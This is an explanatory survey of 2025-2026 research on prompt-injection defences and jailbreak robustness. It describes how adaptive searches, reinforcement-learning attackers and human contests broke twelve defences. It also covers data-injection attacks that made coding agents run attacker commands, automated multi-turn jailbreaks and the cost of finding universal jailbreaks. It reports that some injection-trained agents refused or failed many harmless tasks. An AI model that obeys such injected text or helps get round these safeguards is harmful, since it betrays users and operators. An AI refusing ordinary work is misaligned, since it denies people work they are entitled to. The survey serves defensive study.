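A fixed list also becomes less useful as models change. Many tests of prompt injection use AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle tasks such as email, travel bookings and bank payments. Nasr and colleagues tried AgentDojo's standard attack text on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, and it never succeeded, even without a defence. Any defence added to that model would therefore have had an attack success rate of 0% on this test. An attack that adapted to the model succeeded in 75% of cases. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues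 (2026) think that developers have probably trained many newer models on such well-known attack texts.

### Twelve defences in four groups

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences that work in different ways. Three add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that an algorithm has optimised to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate classifiers that screen text for attacks.

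The remaining two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, that call probably came from the material it read, not from the user.

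The researchers attacked these defences in four ways. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores the results and uses the best ones to improve the next proposals.

| Attack | How it finds better texts |
|---|---|
| Gradients | GCG replaces tokens one at a time, which requires access to the model's parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again, five times per session. After many sessions, training makes it more likely to write attacks like the successful ones |
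| Search | A language model writes new versions of the most promising texts so far, and another model rates them from 1 to 10 |
| People | Contestants write texts, watch what the agent does and revise them |

The researchers used the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. In the reinforcement learning runs, the attacking model received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. The search could send up to 800 queries per case and did not need the target's parameters, but against filters it had access to the filter's confidence.

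The table shows results for six of the defences on AgentDojo. All of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model except MetaSecAlign, which is a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (added text) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
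| Prompt Sandwiching (added text) | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign (training) | 73% | 5% | 96% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON (secret) | 58% | 0% | 89% |

The other defences did no better. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, and GCG succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It could still switch a model protected by Data Sentinel from the user's task to the attacker's, which the model then did about as accurately as an undefended model.

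Each group of defences failed for a different reason. Emphasising the user's request did not help when attackers presented their own goal as a necessary part of that request. Filters had trouble with attacks that read like ordinary office messages, because a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless ones. The training methods used attacks that their designers had generated in advance, unlike adversarial training for image classifiers, which computes new ones at every step.

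Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without a description of MELON, and in 95% with the paper and the code. With the paper and code, it found texts that affected the agent only when the agent was working on the user's real request.

Training a model to resist injections can also make it less useful, although this depends on the method. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested agents based on small models (7 or 8 billion parameters). Ordinary versions failed to produce a valid first action on 2% to 3% of harmless tasks, before they had read any outside material. Versions trained with StruQ failed on 76% to 77%, mostly by producing malformed output, and versions trained with SecAlign refused to act on about 47%. But MetaSecAlign, a later relative of SecAlign, failed on only 5% and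 completed 85.6% of tasks, against 86.6% for an ordinary model. However, a larger version of MetaSecAlign did little to stop an adaptive attacker when Nasr and colleagues tested it.

### What the twelve results leave open

Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's own test procedure, so they warn against comparing success rates between defences. For example, Circuit Breakers was tested on requests for harmful information, while PIGuard was tested on protecting an agent's tools.

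The researchers also tested most defences alone, although a company would probably combine several. When they added filters to MetaSecAlign, the search's success rate fell from 96% to 94% with Protect AI, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. Combining defences can therefore help, but with PIGuard added, MetaSecAlign completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, down from 73%. The researchers say their attacks also got past several filters at once, but give no separate figures for this.

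Success rates also depended on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, they ranged from 47% to 81% under the seven added defences, lower than for most combinations with other models. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates too, but they did not test this.

A filter that fails against a determined attacker can still be useful. With PIGuard in place, the fixed attack succeeded at most 1% of the time on any of the four models, and people who copy known attack texts from the internet may never try anything better. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as part of a larger defence, partly because a company can add one without changing its model. It is less clear whether PIGuard itself is worth using, because in their test it made the agent fail almost half of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

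### People against automated search

More than 500 people took part in Nasr and colleagues' contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. The contest had 40 challenges, with ten models and five defences. Contestants wrote a text for an AI agent to read, then watched whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. They did not know whether a challenge included a defence. Shorter texts earned more points, so contestants had a reason to keep shortening an attack after it worked.

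The researchers report that contestants beat every challenge. Their tables list a success rate of 0.0% per submission for a few challenges, so if the claim is correct, successes on those challenges must have been rare enough to round to zero.

The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. People succeeded in all 29, and the search in 69% of them. But the researchers counted a scenario as a success for people if any contestant solved it, and up to several hundred tried each one, whereas the search had a single run of at most 800 queries. If 300 people each independently had only a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

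The comparison with individuals is more even. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have raised its score. The contest shows that a large group of people can find attacks that one automated run misses, but not that a typical person is better than the search.

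The collective figure is often the relevant one for a defender, because anyone can attack a public chatbot, and a successful attack can be copied by people who could not have written it. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing with people as well as programs, and telling the testers exactly which defences are in place.

### Whether a large attack budget is fair

If a test stops early, nobody can tell whether the defence was strong or the search was too short, and some image defences had come to look robust because of short searches. This is a reason to give the attacker a large amount of computing power, as Nasr and colleagues do, although a designer might object that few real attackers have such resources and that any defence will look bad if the tester can keep trying indefinitely.

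The objection is also weaker because most of these attacks took few queries. When the search succeeded against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 14 queries. The highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate how difficult the hardest cases were. But the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which suggests that the 800-query limit seldom decided the result.

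The objection is stronger when it concerns information. Outsiders often cannot see a filter's confidence score or every step an agent takes, and a company may block an account that keeps sending suspicious texts. A success rate measured without these obstacles is weak evidence of how often attacks on a particular product succeed. But a defence that failed in such a test depends on the obstacles, so its designer should state them in the threat model and test whether they hold. Hiding MELON's design, for example, reduced the attack success rate from 95% to 76%.

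### An attacker who sees only the successes

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against a much more restricted attacker. This attacker does not know which defence the agent uses, cannot see its output and has to write one text for several users with different requests. For example, someone who leaves a fraudulent message in a place that many agents read can count the payments that arrive, but cannot see what went wrong in the other cases. The score of an injected text *x* is

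$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\{\text{the agent does what the attacker wants in case } c\}$$

where *C* is the set of user requests that lead an agent to read the text. The attack begins with known injections and their scores. A language model studies the list, guesses what kind of defence is active and writes a new text. The attacker tries it out, adds its score to the list and repeats the process, for six rounds in total.

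The table shows how often the fixed attack and AutoDojo succeeded against agents based on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. DataFilter removes suspected instructions from the text, and DRIFT plans the agent's actions in advance and checks any changes to the plan.

| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
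| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

These rates are much lower than those Nasr and colleagues reported, whose search had more feedback and attempts. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. So an attacker with little information faces difficulty, though testing on a fixed list still makes these defences look better than they are.

AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack, especially against weak defences, because Ma and colleagues required its final text to differ from all the texts it started with. A real attacker can use whichever text works better, so the higher of the two success rates is closer to the actual risk.

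Attacks succeeded more often when the user left more decisions to the agent. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify everything, such as a change to a given address, with requests that leave the action open, such as doing everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when requests were fully specified and 54.2% when they were open. A filter looks for text that resembles an instruction, but a to-do list consists of instructions, so an attacker's entry does not stand out.

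Defences that restrict the agent's actions did not show this pattern. Attacks against DRIFT and two similar systems, Progent and ROPE, succeeded in at most 11% of cases for any type of request. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so its result needs an independent check more than the others do.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke always stops a deceived model from acting. Designers can instead assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and build the system so that this does little harm. The best-studied example in these tests is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors presented in 2025.

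CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives the user's request but no outside material, and writes a short program that fixes the steps in advance. The other reads the outside material and extracts values from it, but cannot use any tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's note. The program reads the note, has the second model extract the address and sends the report there. If an attacker has hidden in the note an instruction to delete files, the agent does not delete them, because the program contains no step for doing so.

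The attacker could still put a false address in the note. CaMeL therefore also labels each value with its origin and applies rules about how the agent may use it. One rule might forbid sending confidential files to an address taken from a document that outsiders can edit. The protection does not depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the text does not help the attacker as long as the rules cover the harm and the program applies them correctly. Certified defences for images have a similar limit, since they guarantee protection only against the changes named in their proofs.

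Nasr and colleagues, five of whom also helped develop CaMeL, left it out of their test because an attack on it was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They note that such designs suit only some tasks. In the AutoDojo tests, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary performance the most on four of the five models.

Li, Wen and colleagues examined this loss more closely. In AgentDojo, only 6 of 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. The researchers wrote 60 tasks that all require this, for example because a website asks for a code that arrives by email during a purchase. The table shows results for agents based on GPT-4o.

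| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but the agent also completed none of its tasks, so the result is little evidence that CaMeL can protect a useful agent. All 60 tasks were of the kind that CaMeL handles worst, so the result does not describe its general performance. Li and colleagues used a fixed attack, so the low attack success rates against PIGuard and DRIFT may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

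### False data instead of false instructions

Most defences against prompt injection try to stop an agent from obeying instructions in untrusted text. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, showed in July 2026 that an attacker can often do without instructions. Let *I* be the user's and developer's instructions, *T* the data that an agent can trust, such as the sender's address that an email program supplies, and *U* the untrusted data, such as the body of the email. The attacker adds a text *A* to the untrusted data. In an ordinary injection, the model behaves as though *A* were one of its instructions:

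$$\text{LLM}(I,\ T,\ U+A)\ \approx\ \text{LLM}(I+A,\ T,\ U)$$

In a data injection, it behaves as though *A* were trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I,\ T,\ U+A)\ \approx\ \text{LLM}(I,\ T+A,\ U)$$

The agent still does what the user asked, but with false information. For example, it might treat a stranger's comment as if it came from the person in charge of a software project. The attacker does this by imitating the format in which the agent receives its data. A rough imitation often fools a language model, though it usually would not fool an ordinary program.

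Choi and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on products including three programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They could get an agent to run an attacker's command or accept new code without reviewing it. The agents asked the user for permission first, but their explanations repeated the false information, which made the action seem reasonable. All three companies acknowledged the reports.

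The researchers then added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and tested defences on an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One defence, Progent, restricts tool calls with a set of rules. Another adds random characters to the names of data fields, which makes the names hard to forge.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of data injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| Random field names | 83.3% | 28.7% |
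| Progent | 81.4% | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strictest version | 36.5% | 0% |

PromptGuard detected none of the 108 attacks. CaMeL without its rules on data let 25.0% succeed, because the model that reads outside material extracted false values and the program then used them. With its normal rules, CaMeL let 23.1% succeed. Choi and colleagues attribute this to a programming error that removed the labels from some values, so the figure reflects the software they tested more than the design. They reported the error to CaMeL's developers. The strictest version of CaMeL also tracks indirect influences, such as a decision that depends on an untrusted value. It stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent.

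In the same tests, ordinary instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, and 0.2% without any added defence. Choi and colleagues conclude that the model's training already protected it. But they used AgentDojo's existing injections, and GPT-5 Mini had also looked safe against a fixed text before an adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% may therefore be due as much to the age of the attacks as to the difference between instructions and data.

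### Defences that claim to survive adaptive attacks

Some designers now test their own defences against adaptive attacks. Data Sentinel's designers did this before Nasr and colleagues broke it. They trained it with adaptive attacks in mind and reported that it missed almost no attacks, whether generated by GCG or based on simple rules.

*APEX* (2026) presents a more recent defence with a similar claim. Before an agent reads any outside material, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and the permitted sources for each detail, such as the recipient of a payment. It blocks any action the contract does not cover. It also places random markers in untrusted material. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent has used information it should have ignored, and APEX blocks the action.

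Its designers tested it with three existing attacks that adjust to their target, including AutoDojo. The table shows how often attacks on agents with ordinary tools succeeded.

| Defence | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 86.3% |
| MELON | 12.5% | 29.5% |
| CaMeL | 10.8% | 26.3% |
| APEX | 0% | 0% |

APEX also stopped every adaptive attack in the other two tests, which used different kinds of tools. One of these tests was small, with percentages that fit a set of 44 cases. Even if the true attack success rate were 6%, 44 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time.

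A larger reason for caution is that the attacks came from earlier work. They could change their wording in response to results, but nobody had designed them to exploit how APEX writes its contracts or places its markers. Most of the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had also passed adaptive tests by their own designers. There is better reason to expect APEX to hold up than many of those defences, because it restricts actions without needing to recognise attacks, but this protects users only if the contract matches what they asked for.

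The designers exclude some harm from the threat model. If a user asks an agent to reply to an email based on the earlier messages, an attacker who wrote one of those messages may influence the reply without breaking the contract. The designers also acknowledge that a contract written in advance cannot fully express a request to carry out the tasks listed in an email. In the AutoDojo tests, attackers succeeded most often on open-ended requests of this kind.

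## 2025 to 2026: safeguards judged by what an attack costs and gains

By 2025, few people who tested language models expected to find one that nobody could jailbreak. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. If every safeguard can fail, learning that one has failed isn't very informative. Testers therefore began to ask what resources a successful attack requires, who could carry it out and what the attacker gains from it.

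These questions are connected, because attackers can choose between tools. A jailbreak is worth finding only if

$$V_{\text{jailbreak}}-V_{\text{alternative}}\ >\ \frac{C}{n}$$

Here *V* is the value of the help an attacker gets with one task, either from the jailbroken model or from the best alternative, such as a weaker model or a search engine. *C* is the cost of finding the jailbreak, and *n* is the number of tasks it works for. A jailbreak that costs $278 to find and works for 1,000 requests costs 28 cents per request. This is why testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock most of the harmful requests in a domain.

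Early estimates of the cost of an attack were low. According to The Indian Express, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 in 2025 to get harmful answers from six models. Their prompts for misinformation worked every time on models from Meta and DeepSeek.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's main defence against universal jailbreaks was a set of constitutional classifiers, filters that check both what users send to a language model and what it writes back. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. An attacker has to get the main model to answer and also keep the classifiers from recognising the question or the answer.

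*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of the system. They were looking for one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. If successes come at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. So 3,000 hours without a success suggest, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most one per 1,000 hours for people of similar skill.

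The early version also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more practical one, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than an unprotected model and needed 23.7% more computing. Kumari's *Explained* reports that it reduced the attack success rate on 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. But that was a static test. When Anthropic opened a protected model to a week-long public challenge in February 2025, four of 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours, so one universal jailbreak is consistent with the earlier bound, although the two systems were not identical.

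*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A check that takes little computation screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that takes more. Small programs called probes check the model's internal calculations for warning signs. The system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours.

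The hours needed to break a safeguard are an uncertain measure of its strength because they depend heavily on who is attacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. To find one for biological misuse, they needed about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the cost rose from about $33 to more than $1,400. That is a large improvement, but a well-funded attacker could still afford it.

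Automation can also replace expert time. In early 2026, researchers from the same institute published an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which they said had found universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers. The search triggered the classifiers many times before it succeeded, so how difficult the attack is also depends on whether the company blocks accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers.

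### What 1,500 failed attacks show

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, estimated the dollar cost of an attack by running the same attacks against several companies' models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. They drew 1,000 attacks at random from these combinations, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

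The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, and an attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only if it worked on at least four. The table shows the results from July 2026.

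| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

If each attack has the same probability *p* of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

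$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,500 attacks, the limit is 0.2%, but this applies only to a mixture with two random attacks for each one by this expert. The separate limits are 0.3% for random attacks and 0.6% for the expert's. Even 0.3% of 100 million combinations would be 300,000 working jailbreaks.

The Gemini results show that such a bound may reveal little about other attackers. Random attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time and the expert's attacks 46%, although both used the same techniques. Someone who had seen only the random results would have underestimated the expert's success rate by a factor of about 26. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, this expert did no better than the random attacks, but another expert or a different set of techniques might.

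The dollar figures also need care because they were calculated differently. The $58 is FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so the random search on Grok 4.5 cost roughly $3,700 in total. The $14,200 comes from a model of an attacker who tries attacks one by one, checks each on a few requests and runs a longer test on the promising ones. Timm and colleagues also used this model to estimate costs for each domain.

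| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

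*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, while the table lists $206, because the two define cost differently. By the table's definition, the strongest models cost at least 24 to 139 times as much to break as the weaker two, outside biology. By the announcement's headline figures, they cost 51 times as much to break as Gemini and 245 times as much as Grok. The order of the models is the same under both definitions, and it did not change when the researchers varied their other assumptions.

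Where no attack succeeded, the researchers calculated the cost as though about three had. The resulting floor on the average cost of a success depends on how many attacks they tried, so twice as many failures would have doubled it without any change in the model. The floor is the same in every cell of the table without a success, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could also succeed for less than the floor. If 0.2% of attacks work, an attacker needs 500 tries on average but has an 18% chance of succeeding within the first 100.

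The automatic scorer, which decided whether an answer was harmful, also made errors. Compared with human judgements of 600 answers, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the scorer missed a third of harmful answers, so even an attack that worked every time would score only 67% on average.

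The misses can't be spread quite evenly, since the expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But they may partly explain why the table shows no universal jailbreaks in biology for any model. They are less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT in the other domains, because the human check included 200 answers from earlier versions of those models, and none were judged harmful after a second reading of the disputed cases.

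The tests also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because they were too expensive to run on this scale. Timm and colleagues say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so passing FAR.AI's static test shows less about a model's robustness than failing it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with no failures in July. Anthropic may also have had an advantage, because FAR.AI had helped test versions of Anthropic's classifiers, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

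FAR.AI presents the test as a minimum standard, and it is informative as one. A company whose model can be broken for $58 with widely known techniques lacks protections that its competitors already have.

### Longer conversations and automated attackers

Cisco tested what happens when attackers keep trying after a model refuses. Its researchers sent about 30,000 single prompts to 15 models from five companies and made nearly 7,000 multi-message attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the success rate on Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with one message to 73% with several. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4 it rose about ninefold, to nearly 25%. On Anthropic's models it rose from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%.

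Part of such a rise may come from making more attempts. If a single attempt succeeds 2.8% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 25% chance of at least one success, a rise close to the one measured for GPT-5.4.

Amazon's three Nova models, by contrast, did better against several messages than against one. This is odd, because an attacker allowed several messages can stop after the first. The two tests must have differed in more than length, perhaps in the requests or the quality of the attacks. The figure of about 8% for Nova 2 Lite, the lowest in the study, may therefore reflect the attacks more than the model.

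Cisco's percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because Cisco's most common single-prompt failures were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, which do much less harm than help with a chemical weapon. Cisco also sells AI security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. In its tests, longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time, but turning on the model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, cut that rate by more than 40 percentage points. The setting therefore matters for any threat model, and a result for Grok 4.1 Fast is incomplete without it.

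Long conversations used to take up attackers' time, but AI systems can now conduct them. In a study in *Nature Communications*, described by Financial Express, researchers told four reasoning models to persuade nine other models to produce harmful answers, and reported an overall success rate of 97.14%. The attacking models planned their conversations and changed their approach in response to the answers.

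The overall figure is weak evidence of how often any particular pair of models succeeds. If a request counted as a success whenever any of the 36 pairs succeeded, pairs that each succeed independently 10% of the time would together reach 98%. The study is better evidence about cost. Once a model can run the conversation, an attacker pays for computing instead of skilled labour. Better models may also make better attackers, a possibility the researchers call "alignment regression".

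In December 2026, Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, started a public comparison called the Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan, 2026). One of its 17 tests measures how often prompt injection succeeds against an agent within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 2.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%.

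These rates depend heavily on the limit of 15 attacks. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, 2.3% would mean a success rate of 0.16% per attack, and 94.3% would mean 17%. An attacker allowed 150 attacks would then have about a 21% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Argon. The real figure could be lower if the agent keeps resisting in the same situations, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

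Google placed first here, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly in FAR.AI's test. The two tests covered different models and used different attacks, prompt injections in one and jailbreaks in the other.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, controls the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private testing and protective software to AI companies, so it may be ranking some of its own customers. Nvidia, which makes some of the models in the comparison, helped to develop 12 of the 17 tests. Its model still came last on prompt injection, which suggests that the partnership did not tilt that result in its favour. Gray Swan also lets others examine and cite its data, and outside checks protect against bias better than a policy alone.

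### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about what counts as a serious jailbreak took two models off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

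A hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. The US government acted on a different report, by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no immediate, reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

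Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* summarises the government's concern that someone could jailbreak a leading model into producing tools for cyberattacks, and that those tools could reach people who threaten national security. The argument is stronger because the underlying model was shared, so only the safeguards separated the public from the abilities of Mythos 5. The Amazon report showed a gap in those safeguards, and nobody could know on the first day how far it extended.

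Anthropic answered that the attacker had gained nothing. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, whose parameters anyone can download, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also said it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". In its view, the Amazon researchers had got past the block only on requests within this margin and had not unlocked any dangerous abilities.

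The government and Anthropic used different threat models. The government considered whether an attacker could get past a dangerous model's safeguards, while Anthropic considered whether the attacker could then do anything new. Anthropic has the better case about the outputs in the report, because an attacker could have got them from a free model. But its comparison covers only those outputs. Showing that the technique was harmless also required testing it on tasks that only Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but this is the company's account of its own product.

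That account had some outside support. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Techzine considered the jailbreak minor at most and the government's response out of proportion, but admitted that it knew few of the details.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known attack and does not cover attacks adapted to evade the classifier. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and some of these will come from defenders looking for flaws in their own software.

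### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

During the dispute, neither side could refer to an agreed scale for rating jailbreaks, like the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for ordinary software flaws. In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a 0-to-4 scale for jailbreaks that lead to cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, later published a similar draft, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the draft's four scores.

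| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools can do | About as capable as the model without any safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to guide every step | A novice can carry out an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires very large spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

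The draft groups the scores into severity and likelihood and combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it sets both a lower and an upper limit on the rating. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools can't get a high rating, however easy it is to find and use. The developer should still address a problem that scores zero, but ordinary security procedures are enough. In Anthropic's version, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would have received the lowest rating on its scale, and there would have been little reason to suspend the models.

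An earlier scale by 0DIN, a company that collects reports of jailbreaks, shows how much the choice of scores matters. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the formula is

$$\text{score}=10\,(0.25\,B_V+0.15\,B_M+0.3\,R+0.3\,F)$$

where *B*_V and *B*_M are the shares of companies and models affected, *R* is the share of subjects the technique works for, and *F* is the quality of the answers. A technique that works on every model and every subject gets 10, even if all the answers are in a public library. Under the Forum's draft, the same technique would score zero for capability gain. 0DIN's formula measures how badly the safeguards failed, which is useful to the people who have to repair them. The Forum's draft is closer to measuring how much worse off the public is.

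Capability gain is also the hardest score to determine because the tools it is compared with keep changing. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have been serious, but one that reveals it today adds nothing because every scanner can find it. In discussing its danger thresholds for cyber abilities, the Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that an advanced capability may later become routine for defenders.

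Rating a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools can hide a rising overall risk when those tools include other AI models. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any comparable model adds less, so the jailbreak's rating falls, even though the other models' safeguards have not improved and the public is in more danger. Each rating may still be correct, since attackers would have no reason to break the better-protected models. A comparison such as FAR.AI's would reveal the weak model, so the ratings are safest to use alongside one.

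Companies also have an interest in how these scales turn out. Techzine warned in the summer that Anthropic was trying to write rules for the whole industry, and noted that OpenAI was not listed as a partner. That objection is somewhat weaker now because OpenAI is a founding member of the Forum, but the companies whose safeguards fail are still drafting the scale used to rate how much each failure matters. They have the most reason to set the capability gain score low, and it is also the score outsiders can check most directly, by giving the same task to other models.
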